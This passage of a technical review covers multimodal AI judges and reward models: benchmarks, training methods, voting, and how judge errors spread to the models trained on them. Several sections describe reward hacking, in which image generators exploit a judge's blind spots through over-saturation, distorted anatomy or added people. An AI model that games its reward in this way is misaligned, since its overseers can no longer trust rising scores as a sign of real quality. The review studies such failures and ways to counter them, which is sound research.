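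1. In the cold start, the judge imitates critiques by GPT-4o, taken from a set of 5,000 comparisons of generated images. Wang, Li and colleagues kept only those with the right verdict.
2. In rejection sampling, the judge writes its own critiques for a large set of comparisons involving images and videos. It then trains on the ones that reached the right verdict.
3. The comparisons it got wrong go into GRPO. The judge writes eight critiques for each and earns one point for the format and one for the right verdict.

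The table gives accuracy on VL-RewardBench in per cent.

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 76.5 | 58.1 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| UnifiedReward with GRPO on the verdict alone | 77.8 | 59.1 | 65.5 | 67.4 |
| After the cold start | 76.0 | 56.7 | 65.2 | 66.0 |
| After rejection sampling | 77.6 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 69.3 |
| Finished judge, with critique | 78.1 | 72.7 | 66.0 | 72.3 |
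| Finished judge, without critique | 77.9 | 70.5 | 65.4 | 71.3 |

Wang, Li and colleagues also report that overall accuracy rose from 67.5 to 73.8 per cent, or to 73.1 without the critique. Averaging the category scores, weighted by the number of pairs in each category, instead gives about 62.6, 71.8 and 70.3, so the macro averages are safer to use.

The finished judge scored 5.7 points higher than UnifiedReward when it wrote a critique before its verdict, and 4.7 points higher when it did not. On one test of generated videos, accuracy rose from 77.2 per cent to 82.3 per cent with a critique and 81.6 per cent without. Most of the improvement therefore came from training, and writing a critique while judging added little. Wang, Li and colleagues call this implicit reasoning.

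Writing critiques may still have been necessary during training, but the evidence is weak. GRPO on the verdict alone added only 0.8 points, but this control apparently skipped rejection sampling, and GRPO learns little from one-word verdicts because they vary so little. If a judge gives the same verdict 95 per cent of the time, all eight samples agree in about two-thirds of the groups, and the advantages in those groups are zero. A better control would have trained the judge by imitation on the correct verdicts for the same comparisons, without the critiques.

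The cold start made the judge worse on every test in Wang, Li and colleagues' paper that allows a comparison. Learning what a good critique looks like evidently wasn't enough, and accuracy rose only once training selected critiques by whether they led to the right verdict. The researchers cite earlier work according to which reinforcement learning can only amplify abilities a model already has. If that is right, their gains came from ability that UnifiedReward already had but wasn't using.

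Oddly, a method for teaching reasoning improved accuracy by 14.6 points on hallucination pairs but by only 0.9 on reasoning pairs. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that reasoning about images mainly requires understanding the visual content more deeply. Familiarity may also have helped, since 30,000 of the training comparisons came from LLaVA-Critic's data, which shares sources with VL-RewardBench.

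They also argue that a correct verdict indicates a sound critique, because the judge has to derive the verdict from its scores. This seems too optimistic. With two candidates, arbitrary scores would favour the right one about half the time. Adding up scores can also let style outweigh a factual mistake. Suppose a judge gives the correct restroom answer 9 for accuracy, 6 for completeness and 6 for clarity, and the longer, wrong one 4, 9 and 9. The wrong answer wins by 22 to 21, even though the judge noticed the mistake.

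Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) raise the same worry about lucky verdicts in *VR-Thinker*, a work on judging videos. Their training data includes human preferences for each criterion and overall, and they reward the judge for matching both. If every preference can go to either video or be a tie, a judge that gives verdicts on three criteria and an overall verdict has $3^4 = 81$ possible sets of verdicts instead of three, so it rarely gets everything right by luck.

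### Taking a vote

A developer can also have the judge write several critiques and take the majority verdict. Li and colleagues tried this on VL-RewardBench with up to nine runs per pair. GPT-4o's macro average rose from 60.3 per cent with one run to 62.7 per cent with seven, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed about the same. With five runs instead of one, Qwen2-VL-72B scored 1.7 points lower and Molmo-72B scored 2.6 points lower.

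Voting can lower accuracy because it amplifies whatever a judge tends to conclude about a pair. Write $p$ for the probability that a single run is right about that pair. If the runs are independent, the majority of five is right with probability

$$P_5 = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

For $p = 0.6$ this is 0.68, and for $p = 0.4$ it is 0.32. Using five critiques therefore raises the chance of error on the harder pair from 60 to 68 per cent.

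A judge can lose accuracy this way even if it is right more than half the time overall. For example, a judge might always be right on 40 per cent of the pairs and have a 40 per cent chance of being right on each of the others. Its accuracy is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 64 per cent, with one run, and falls to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.32, or 59 per cent, with a majority vote over five.

Qwen2-VL-72B and Molmo-72B were both below 50 per cent on the general and hallucination pairs, so voting must have hurt them on many of those pairs. GPT-4o-mini was also below 50 per cent in both categories, but voting did not hurt it. Its runs may have agreed with one another, in which case extra votes would not change the verdicts. This is plausible because Li and colleagues used settings that add little randomness to a model's output.

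VL-RewardBench makes voting look more harmful than it usually is, since most of its pairs were selected because small models misjudged them. On ordinary pairs, most judges are probably right more than half the time, and voting should help slightly or do nothing. But a vote only makes the model's usual verdict more certain, so if the model counts two sinks in most runs, more critiques will produce a larger majority for two.

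### Asking about one detail at a time

A judge's overall score can also hide a difference that the judge can detect. In *AlphaGRPO*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated two images of a tree that should partly hide a bench behind it. Only one got this right, but Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B gave both an overall quality score of 0.848 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then asked the same model whether the tree partially hides the bench, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. The incorrect image got 0.592 and the correct one 0.914.

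The model still gave "Yes" the higher probability for the failed image. The two images received different scores because Huang and colleagues recorded that probability. If they had recorded only the word, both images would have passed and the scores would have been equal again.

Huang and colleagues turned this into a full reward. A language model splits each request into yes-or-no questions about the content of the image, such as its objects and their positions, and about its quality, such as the texture of surfaces. It also replaces vague questions with ones about visible evidence, so that "Is the coffee hot?" becomes a question about steam rising from the cup. The judge's score for a question is

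$$v = \frac{P_{\text{Yes}}}{P_{\text{Yes}} + P_{\text{No}}}$$

The reward is the square root of the average content score times the average quality score.

Beyond this one illustrative pair of images, Huang and colleagues trained two image generators with each kind of reward, using the same judge model. The table shows the generators' scores on GenEval, which tests how well images match their prompts.

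| Reward | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Bagel |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.8 | 84.0 |
| Overall score | 82.9 | 81.7 |
| Separate questions | 86.0 | 85.1 |

When the judge's replies counted only as yes or no, Bagel scored 84.0, the same as before training. Both the questions and the probabilities seem to have mattered, though some of these differences are small.

The judge in this method writes no critique. It still makes separate checks, but it answers each question on its own, so a mistake in one answer cannot become the premise of the next. However, the method does not penalize a defect that no question covers. It suits image generation particularly well because the request states what the image should contain, so "Yes" is the desired answer to every question. A question about how many sinks a room has does not provide a list of things to check, so MJ1's prompt and BIRCH take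 their checks from the candidate answers, which can mislead the judge.

The wording of the question can also affect the verdict. Huang and colleagues had Bagel examine an image of a hand and scissors with a misplaced shadow. Bagel found no mistakes when asked whether the image contained any, but it identified the shadow when told that there were mistakes and asked to find them. They conclude that the instruction activates an ability the model already has. But a model told to find mistakes may also find some in a flawless image, so the instruction may only have made Bagel stricter.

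### Judges that can look again

Critiques, votes and separate questions all work with the visual tokens the model already has, but a judge with tools can get new ones. *ARM-Thinker* (2025) describes a judge that crops images and retrieves pages from long documents to check details before giving a verdict.

Cropping can help because models compress images, and enlarging a crop gives small details more visual tokens. In Gemma 3, a label that fills 56 by 56 pixels gets a single token. If a judge crops the surrounding 224 by 224 pixels and enlarges them to the full 896 by 896, the same label gets sixteen. If the original photograph was larger than 896 by 896, the crop can also restore detail that was lost when the model scaled it down.

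*ARM-Thinker* reports average improvements of 16.2 per cent on tests of reward models and 9.6 per cent on tasks that require tools. However, reinforcement learning taught the judge both when to call its tools and how to judge, so these figures don't measure the tools' contribution separately.

VR-Thinker, which is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, judges pairs of generated videos. Each frame takes up about 500 tokens, so judges usually receive only a small sample of the frames; VR-Thinker receives eight by default. On one test, about a sixth of the videos have around 173 frames, and the defect that decides a comparison may be in a frame the judge never received. VR-Thinker can request more frames when evidence is missing or the two videos seem nearly equal.

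To keep the sequence short, the system removes the requested frames after a set number of rounds. The memory needed for images is roughly

$$(N_{\text{in}} + p\,N_{\text{ex}})\,V$$

where $N_{\text{in}}$ is the number of frames at the start, $N_{\text{ex}}$ the number that each request adds, $p$ the number of rounds they stay and $V$ the tokens per frame. The total doesn't grow with the number of requests. Before the frames disappear, the judge writes a short note of what they showed. This brings back the weakness of written critiques, because a wrong note stays in the sequence after the evidence against it has gone.

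Wang, Liu and colleagues compared VR-Thinker with UnifiedReward-Think, which cannot retrieve more frames. The table gives percentage accuracy, excluding ties. The long videos are the longest tenth of the videos in each test.

| Test | UnifiedReward-Think, all | VR-Thinker, all | UnifiedReward-Think, long | VR-Thinker, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | 80.4 | 82.3 | 76.4 | 81.4 |
| VideoGen-Reward | 79.1 | 80.5 | 76.7 | 79.6 |
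| MJ-Bench-Video | 71.9 | 75.6 | 69.6 | 74.8 |

VR-Thinker's lead on the full tests is doubtful. Wang, Li and colleagues reported 82.3 and 80.5 per cent for UnifiedReward-Think on the first two, the same scores as VR-Thinker. The two groups probably ran UnifiedReward-Think differently. The long videos are better evidence, since VR-Thinker's lead is larger there on all three tests, as one would expect if the extra frames help. VR-Thinker's accuracy also fell clearly when it received random frames instead of the ones it had requested. The choice of frames therefore mattered, although irrelevant frames may also have lowered accuracy because VR-Thinker was trained to receive relevant ones.

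Tools can give a judge visual evidence it lacks, which writing a critique cannot. They don't improve the encoder, which processes a crop or a new frame just as it processed the original image. The judge also has to choose the right place to look, and it is unlikely to zoom in if its first reading of the image already gives two sinks.

A judge that uses tools can still depend on an answer key, too. The verifier in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) chooses among several checks for each answer, including whether it fits the image, but its prompt also includes the correct answer.

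### Reward models that write nothing

*InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents a scalar reward model with 7 billion parameters, IXC-2.5-Reward, whose macro average on VL-RewardBench was 70.0 per cent. GPT-4o scored 62.4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 62.5, though both wrote out their reasoning. This suggests that critiques are not the main source of a judge's accuracy, because if they were, scalar models made from similar base models should do much worse.

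That lead comes entirely from the 183 general pairs, on which IXC-2.5-Reward scored 84.7 per cent and GPT-4o 49.1. IXC-2.5-Reward scored below GPT-4o on hallucination and reasoning pairs, and over all 1,250 pairs both scored 65.8. Zang and colleagues attribute the result on general pairs to ties, because generative judges often rate two answers as equal while a scalar model almost always gives them different scores. Another likely reason is that Zang and colleagues trained on data from VLFeedback and WildVision, the two collections that the general pairs come from.

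A fairer test requires the same base model and training data for each design. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) came close to this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and about 200,000 comparisons. GPT-4o wrote the example critiques for the designs that needed them. In the table, the first column of scores shows the macro average on VL-RewardBench and the others show categories of Multimodal RewardBench, all in per cent.

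| Design | VL-RewardBench | Short visual questions | Mathematics | Coding | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 75.6 | 84.3 | 78.5 | 49.3 | 42.9 |
| Critique, then a scalar score | 62.8 | 80.2 | 63.4 | 52.3 | 78.5 |
| Verdict as text, no critique | 73.1 | 83.9 | 76.1 | 55.5 | 75.3 |
| Reasoning, then verdict | 64.1 | 83.8 | 74.9 | 57.4 | 95.7 |
| Reasoning, then verdict, with reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 86.5 | 83.1 | 79.6 | 99.6 |

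Among the generative judges trained only by imitation, adding written reasoning lowered the score on VL-RewardBench by 9 points. UnifiedReward-Think's cold start had a similar but smaller effect. On Multimodal RewardBench, the reasoning judge's advantage comes from the safety category. Over the other six categories, the scalar model averages 68.1 per cent, the verdict-only judge 68.3, and the reasoning judge 68.6.

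Reinforcement learning changes the result. The judge in the last row averages 79.3 per cent over the same six categories, with its largest lead in coding. Its scores match those Zhang and colleagues list for R1-Reward, an already released judge, so its training may have differed from that of the others in more than the reinforcement learning stage. It still scores below the scalar model on VL-RewardBench. For text, Liu and colleagues find that generative models typically beat scalar ones built on the same base model in some reasoning settings, particularly when choosing among several answers.

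Zhang and colleagues think that the generative judges do well on safety and coding because of knowledge in the base model, and that a scalar model could catch up with the right training data. Their experiments support this for safety, where scalar models trained on other collections scored up to 97.7 per cent. But no collection they tried raised a scalar model above 57.2 per cent on coding. Written reasoning may be more useful for coding because the judge has to follow a program step by step.

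A scalar model still depends on its base model. On VL-RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues got an overall accuracy of 74.8 per cent with InternVL3-8B, 79.8 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 82.8 with Qwen2.5-VL-32B, using the same scalar design for all three. Zang and colleagues froze the encoder and the layer connecting it to the language model, so IXC-2.5-Reward receives the same visual tokens as its base model. A scalar model can also share errors with a policy built from the same base.

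How the model turns its internal state into a score also matters. Zhang and colleagues raised the macro average from 70.3 to 75.6 per cent by replacing the single scoring layer with two layers and a suitable activation function between them. That gain is nearly as large as the one UnifiedReward got from all its reasoning training.

For reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues prefer the scalar design because it is simpler and cheaper to run. A developer who uses it loses the critique, which is the easiest way to find out why the model made a mistake. Zang and colleagues used IXC-2.5-Reward to find bad examples in training data, and the low-scoring examples often contained invented details or answers that didn't match the image. But people had to work out what was wrong with each one. Flex-Judge's critique of the answer about Nobel Prize winners was more informative because it showed the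 step where the judge went wrong.

A critique doesn't always reliably show how the judge reached its verdict. UnifiedReward-Think is almost as accurate without writing a critique, so many of its verdicts probably don't depend on the reasons it gives.

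## What the judge's errors do to the model trained on them

During training, the policy receives the judge's scores but not its reasons. The effect of the judge's mistakes therefore depends on which answers it overrates and how consistently. Some mistakes only slow learning, while others train the policy to give worse answers.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a judge awards one point to each answer it accepts, and accepts 70 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. If its mistakes are random, a correct answer earns 0.4 points more than a wrong one on average. When one correct answer is compared with one wrong answer, the wrong one scores higher 9 per cent of the time. Over 100 comparisons, the average lead of the correct answers has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so it is almost certain to be positive. Training uses many thousands of graded answers, so random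 mistakes largely cancel out, though the policy needs more answers to learn as much as it would from a judge that made no mistakes.

A systematic error favours the same kind of answer every time. Suppose the judge gives one point for each answer it accepts, and accepts 60 per cent of answers that contain a plausible false detail but only 40 per cent of plain correct ones. Answers with the false detail then score 0.2 points higher on average, and a larger sample makes it more certain that they will come out ahead.

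Accuracy on a test set therefore doesn't fully predict how much harm a judge will do. A judge that is right on 95 per cent of pairs can do more damage than one that is right on 70 per cent, if the first judge's mistakes all favour something the policy can easily add to its answers. The preference for informative answers is an error of this kind, as are the mistakes that the judge and policy share. The leniency that explanations caused in JUPE would cancel out if every answer had an explanation, but if only some answers have one, it favours those answers.

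### How GRPO turns a wrong score into a habit

Suppose a policy answers a question four times. Two answers are correct, and the judge gives each 3 points. The other two add a plausible false detail, which the judge scores as thoroughness, and they get 5 points each. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1. The correct answers therefore have an advantage of −1 and the others +1, so the update makes the policy more likely to add the false detail.

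A later group might contain three answers with the false detail and one without, scoring 5, 5, 5 and 3. The correct answer's advantage is now −1.73, so the update pushes harder against it as it becomes rare. Once all four answers contain the false detail, every advantage is zero. The judge's scores then do nothing to reverse the change, and only the penalty for drifting from the reference copy pulls the policy back.

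The size of the judge's mistake hardly matters, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group. Scores of 4.9 and 5.0 would produce the same advantages as 3 and 5. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, attributes some of the failures it describes to this step. When the scores in a group are very close, GRPO turns tiny gaps into large advantages, and the policy learns to exploit whatever caused the gaps. With HPSv2, a scalar model of human preferences, the reward kept rising while the images became severely over-saturated and their quality collapsed at around step 160. UnifiedReward's scores varied more within each group, and the policy took longer to exploit them.

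*Pref-GRPO* compares the images in a group with one another and rewards relative preference instead of raw scores, which made training much steadier. This should help when the score gaps are small and meaningless, but it can't help when the judge consistently prefers the wrong answer, since the two answers with the false detail would win every comparison with the two correct ones.

### Choosing among finished answers

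Best-of-N selection is a milder test of a judge, because the policy doesn't change. Li and colleagues used it to test whether accuracy on VL-RewardBench predicts a judge's usefulness. Two policies, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, generated eight answers to each MMMU-Pro question, and six judges chose among them by comparing pairs. The correlation between a judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench and the improvement it produced was 0.946 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.914 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. GPT-4o, the strongest judge, raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score from 35.7 to 52.5 per cent.

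With only six judges, the strength of the relationship is uncertain. The usual approximation gives 95 per cent intervals of about 0.58 to 0.99 for the first correlation and 0.40 to 0.99 for the second. Both correlations come from the same judges, so the second adds less evidence than an independent result would. The trial is good evidence that judges with much higher benchmark scores tend to select better answers, but it can't show that a judge scoring only a few points higher will do so.

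The correlation also does not establish the cause. The six judges differ in general ability, and a judge that can solve MMMU-Pro questions can pick the right answer by solving them, as the first view predicts. Some of the reasoning pairs in VL-RewardBench also come from MMMU-Pro, which should strengthen the correlation.

Selection also limits the damage a judge can do, because choosing the best of eight answers can make any kind of answer at most eight times as common. If one answer in 1,000 contains a feature that the judge overrates, at most 8 in 1,000 will contain it after selection. In training, the increases compound, so a flaw that barely affects best-of-eight selection can come to affect most of the policy's answers. If each update raised the odds of the feature by 1 per cent, it would be in about 95 per cent of answers after 1,000 updates.

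### Letting the judge decide

After their offline tests, Chen and colleagues ran a small trial, also text-only, in which a judge decided which of the optimiser's changes to the instructions to keep. For comparison, they replaced the judge with either a program that had the answer key or a random choice.

They first screened the judges, keeping those whose confidence interval for AUC, computed by comparing answers to the same question, lay wholly above 0.5. The table gives averages over three runs for factual questions and two for mathematics. The final score is the share of held-out questions answered correctly with the finished document, graded against the answer key.

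| Task | Gate | AUC | Final score | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Answer key | – | 0.908 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Factual questions | Judge that passed | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Factual questions | Judge that failed | 0.620 | 0.842 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Factual questions | Random | – | 0.875 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Mathematics | Answer key | – | 0.363 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
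| Mathematics | Judge that failed | 0.425 | 0.238 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mathematics | Random | – | 0.350 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The judges that failed the screen accepted harmful changes at rates of 0.33 and 0.50. The one that passed accepted none, but it rejected many good changes. Its final score was no better than that of a judge that failed, and it was lower than the random gate's, although those two ranges overlap. Using a judge that passed the screen seems to have protected the document from harm without improving it much.

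In mathematics, the judge did worse than the random gate. Its two runs ended between 0.225 and 0.250, compared with 0.325 to 0.375 for the random gate. A systematic error would be expected to have this effect, since an AUC below 0.5 means the judge tends to prefer wrong answers. But two runs are very few, and even the answer key did little better than the random gate on this task. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a judge that passes would remain reliable under long optimisation, when the optimiser has more chances to find its weaknesses.

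### Judges compared with other rewards

Zhang and colleagues trained a multimodal policy, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with four different rewards. The first came from R1-Reward, a judge that reasons before giving its verdict, and the second from BaseReward, their own scalar model. The third gave one point for an exact match with the known answer and nothing otherwise. The fourth gave one point for an exact match and otherwise used BaseReward's score, mapped to the range from 0 to 1. Each run used GRPO with eight answers per question. The table gives results on four of their tests, in per cent.

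| Reward | Hallucination | Real-world reasoning | WildVision (conversation) | MathVista (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.1 | 36.9 | 48.4 | 61.8 |
| R1-Reward | 44.9 | 38.1 | 51.4 | 61.2 |
| BaseReward | 45.4 | 38.8 | 54.0 | 60.9 |
| Exact match | 46.3 | 36.4 | 46.4 | 63.1 |
| Exact match, then BaseReward | 47.5 | 39.4 | 54.0 | 64.3 |

Both learned rewards made the policy better at conversation and slightly worse at mathematics, though the fall was less than 1 point and could be chance. The exact-match reward made it better at mathematics and worse at conversation. Exact match gives no credit for clarity or helpfulness, so it too has a systematic error on questions where those qualities matter. Combining the two kinds of reward gave the best or joint-best result on all four tests.

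R1-Reward scored 82.2 per cent on Multimodal RewardBench, against 72.8 for BaseReward, but on VL-RewardBench it scored 71.9 against BaseReward's 82.2. A developer who relied on the first benchmark would have chosen the judge that mostly gave smaller gains in training. R1-Reward also needed a lot of computation, because it had to compare every answer with every other in both orders, which took 56 comparisons per question. BaseReward had far more training data, so these results don't show whether scalar models make better rewards in general.

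### Image generators that exploit their judge

Reward hacking, or over-optimisation, occurs when a policy's reward keeps rising but its output stops improving or gets worse. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* using Janus-Pro-1B, a small image generator. They trained it with different rewards for up to about 3,000 steps and tracked several scores that were not used in training. The rewards included ORM, a multimodal model that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt; HPS, a scalar model of human preferences; and an object detector.

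When ORM was the reward, its own score rose steadily, while scores for human preference, aesthetics and image quality fell. The images became simpler and centred on the requested objects. Every reward, including a combination of HPS and the detector, also led to structural faults such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, or a human body merged with a bear's head.

To test whether the rewards could detect such faults, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 human-labeled pairs of images, each with one sound image and one faulty image for the same prompt. Accuracy in the table counts a tie as half correct.

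| Reward | Sound image scores higher | Tie | Faulty image scores higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

ORM gave both images the same score in 74 per cent of the pairs. In the other 53, it favoured the image without the fault 39 times. Its main weakness is therefore that it misses faults, rather than that it prefers faulty images. This can still harm training, because equal scores give the policy no incentive to avoid faults. If faulty images happen to show the requested objects more clearly, the policy will learn to produce them.

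Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward as a remedy. They prompt Qwen2.5-VL-7B to say whether an image contains unrealistic faults, and compute the score from the probability of "no". They used about 200 example images to optimise the prompt's wording and left the model's parameters unchanged. The base model could evidently detect many of the faults when prompted well, which supports the second view, although the wording may partly suit the kind of image they used.

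Although the generators were worse than the original by some measures, they scored higher for realism on WISE, a separate test of image generation. Training with ORM alone raised the score from 0.355 to 0.475, and adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.560. The automated measures give conflicting results on whether ORM made the images better or worse overall. The human labels show what the judges miss, but they don't measure how much quality the trained generator lost.

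A larger base model and much more human data don't remove the problem. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar reward model from Qwen3.6-27B on about 5 million human votes between pairs of images. They then used it to train FLUX.2-dev, a strong open image generator. The reward kept rising, but image quality soon levelled off and then declined. The same happened with PickScore, a public model of human preferences.

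One reason is that votes don't reliably show whether an image contains exactly what the prompt requested. *AutoRubric-T2I* gives the example of a prompt that asks only for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. A generator trained on HPSv3, another scalar preference model, added a person to the scene and still received a high score. People often like pictures of people, so a reward model can learn to favour images with people in them even when the prompt doesn't ask for any.

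### Withholding the reward for known tricks

Ban and colleagues therefore combined their preference model with a multimodal judge that answers yes-or-no questions about each image. Some questions check that the image contains what the prompt requested. Others check for unwanted additions, but these apply only when the prompt calls for a literal reading. An image of a country road in an Impressionist style, for example, can include flowers that the prompt didn't mention.

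Further questions look for tricks that the researchers had already caught the generator using, such as adding garbled text or making a cartoon look like a photograph. If the judge detects one, it cancels any positive preference score. With $z$ for the preference score relative to the batch average, and $v = 1$ if the judge detects a trick and 0 otherwise, the score that enters the reward is

$$\bar{z} = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

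An image with garbled text and a preference score of +1.5 gets a reward of 0, while one with a score of −0.5 keeps that score. Images get no bonus for avoiding a trick, because the generator could then raise its reward by passing the detector instead of making a better image.

In blind votes by users of the Arena leaderboard, the trained FLUX.2-dev scored 1,202 and the original 1,133, a gap that corresponds to winning about 60 per cent of direct comparisons. This is an improvement in human ratings, though the researchers work at Arena and trained their preference model on votes from the same leaderboard. The vetoes also cover only tricks that someone has noticed. And since Qwen3.6-27B is both the judge and the base of the preference model, both could miss a fault that it cannot detect.

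A judge also helped in image editing. *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing* (2026) trained the image editor FLUX.Kontext with a 7-billion-parameter judge that reasons before scoring. The editor's overall test score rose from 5.77 to 6.24, and people preferred its edits to the original model's by a net margin of 23.2. Reinforcement learning had made the judge stricter than an earlier version. It gave lower rewards during the editor's training but led to better edits, so the height of the reward curve is a poor way to compare judges.

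### Rewarding what is seen over what is heard

A judge can also push a policy towards the wrong source of evidence. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, studied models that answer questions about clips with sound. If the question is which instrument is playing, the image should have no influence on the answer. To measure its influence, they took two clips with different answers and tried all four combinations of their images and sounds. Write $E_V$ for the average effect of swapping the image on the model's preference between the two answers, and $E_A$ for the effect of swapping the sound. Their Shortcut Index is

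$$\text{SI} = \frac{|E_V|}{|E_A| + |E_V|}$$

A model that ignores the image has an index of 0 on questions about sound. The tested models had indexes close to 0.5, so the image affected their answers about as much as the sound did.

Ma and Lin then tried several rewards in 1,000 steps of GRPO. In one version, a judge scored the policy's descriptions of the image and the sound. The two scores had equal weight, but the judge awarded the visual score about three times as often as the sound score. Training increased the effect of the image on answers to questions about sound and left the effect of the sound unchanged. The index rose by 0.019, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.005 to 0.033.

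That change is small, and the judge isn't the only cause. Two other judge-based rewards increased both effects but barely changed the index, and a fourth gave no clear result. GRPO without a judge, which rewarded only correct answers and the right format, increased the effect of the image about twice as much as that of the sound. In ordinary clips, a policy that recognises a cello on screen can answer correctly without listening, so rewarding correct answers also rewards this shortcut.

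Training on the swapped clips themselves did work, with the correct answer taken from the sound whenever the question was about sound. This lowered the index from 0.559 to 0.224 on questions that Ma and Lin had held back for a final test. The method needs pairs of clips with known answers, but no judge.

In *Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning*, Han, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object to judge rewards for a related reason. They argue that a judge comparing two explanations can't determine whether the policy detected a frown or just inferred it from an angry voice. Their reward instead measures how many visual, vocal and emotional cues from an annotated explanation appear in the policy's reasoning. They also add a training term that makes the policy's statements about the video depend on the video, and its statements about the sound depend on the sound.

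The policy trained by Han, Zhu and colleagues mentioned 70.4 per cent of the cues people had noted, compared with 54.9 per cent for AffectGPT-R1, which they describe as using a judge. This is weak evidence against judges, because the two models were trained differently. Even a version of their policy trained with no reward for perception reached 58.0 per cent. Adding their cue reward raised that to 62.6 per cent, and the rest of the gain came with an additional training term. Their method also depends on annotated explanations, which are a kind of answer key.

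### Models that grade their own images

Some multimodal models can both read and generate images, so the same model can be the policy and the judge. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) improved an image generator this way in *Learning to Generate via Understanding*, although shared error might be expected to be worst when one model does both jobs. Their method, GvU, starts from X-Omni, which usually understands images better than it generates them.

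The model generates an image from a prompt, then reads the image and computes how probable the words of the prompt are. It writes no critique. For a prompt of $L$ tokens $T_1, \dots, T_L$ and an image $I$, the reward is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$R(T, I) = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{L} p(T_j \mid I, T_1, \dots, T_{j-1})\right)^{1/L}$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the reward is 0.1. An image that shows the last item more clearly might raise its probability to 0.16, which would double the reward to 0.2.

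Pan, Li and colleagues trained X-Omni with GRPO on 50,000 text prompts, with no outside judge and no training images. Its score rose from 0.68 to 0.81 on GenEval, which checks images with object detectors, and from 0.282 to 0.404 on GenEval++, a harder version that GPT-4.1 grades. Performance improved steadily over 12,000 steps. The model's own reward and these outside measures of accuracy rose together. By contrast, Bagel's GenEval score fell when Huang and colleagues trained it on a judge's overall score in *AlphaGRPO*.

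The likely explanation is that the model could recognise mistakes it still made when generating. A version of X-Omni with weaker image generation fits this explanation. It was slightly better at understanding images but scored only 0.21 on GenEval, and GvU raised that score by 138 per cent, to about 0.50. But a poor generator has more room to improve under any method, so the larger gain isn't conclusive.

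The prompt also largely specifies what a correct image should show, but the model still has to see whether the image matches. If it can't tell four benches from five, its reward can't train it to draw the right number. The counting score rose from 0.60 to 0.74 on GenEval but fell from 0.50 to 0.40 on the GenEval++ prompts that test counting alone, though that drop is small enough to be chance.

To test whether the reward responds to details, Pan, Li and colleagues deleted words for number, colour or position from the prompts and found that the reward fell. This result is less convincing than it sounds, because a geometric mean falls whenever tokens that were easier than average to predict are removed, whether or not the image made them easier to predict. Replacing the words instead, for example "three" with "four", would have been a better test.

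Training apparently didn't damage the judge, since X-Omni's scores on six tests of image understanding hardly changed. Damage was possible because the model uses shared parameters to interpret and generate images. GenEval and GenEval++ mainly check whether the right objects are present in the right number, colour and position, so an image with the correct objects and a duplicated limb could pass. Scores on these two tests therefore can't rule out the kind of fault that Hong and colleagues found.
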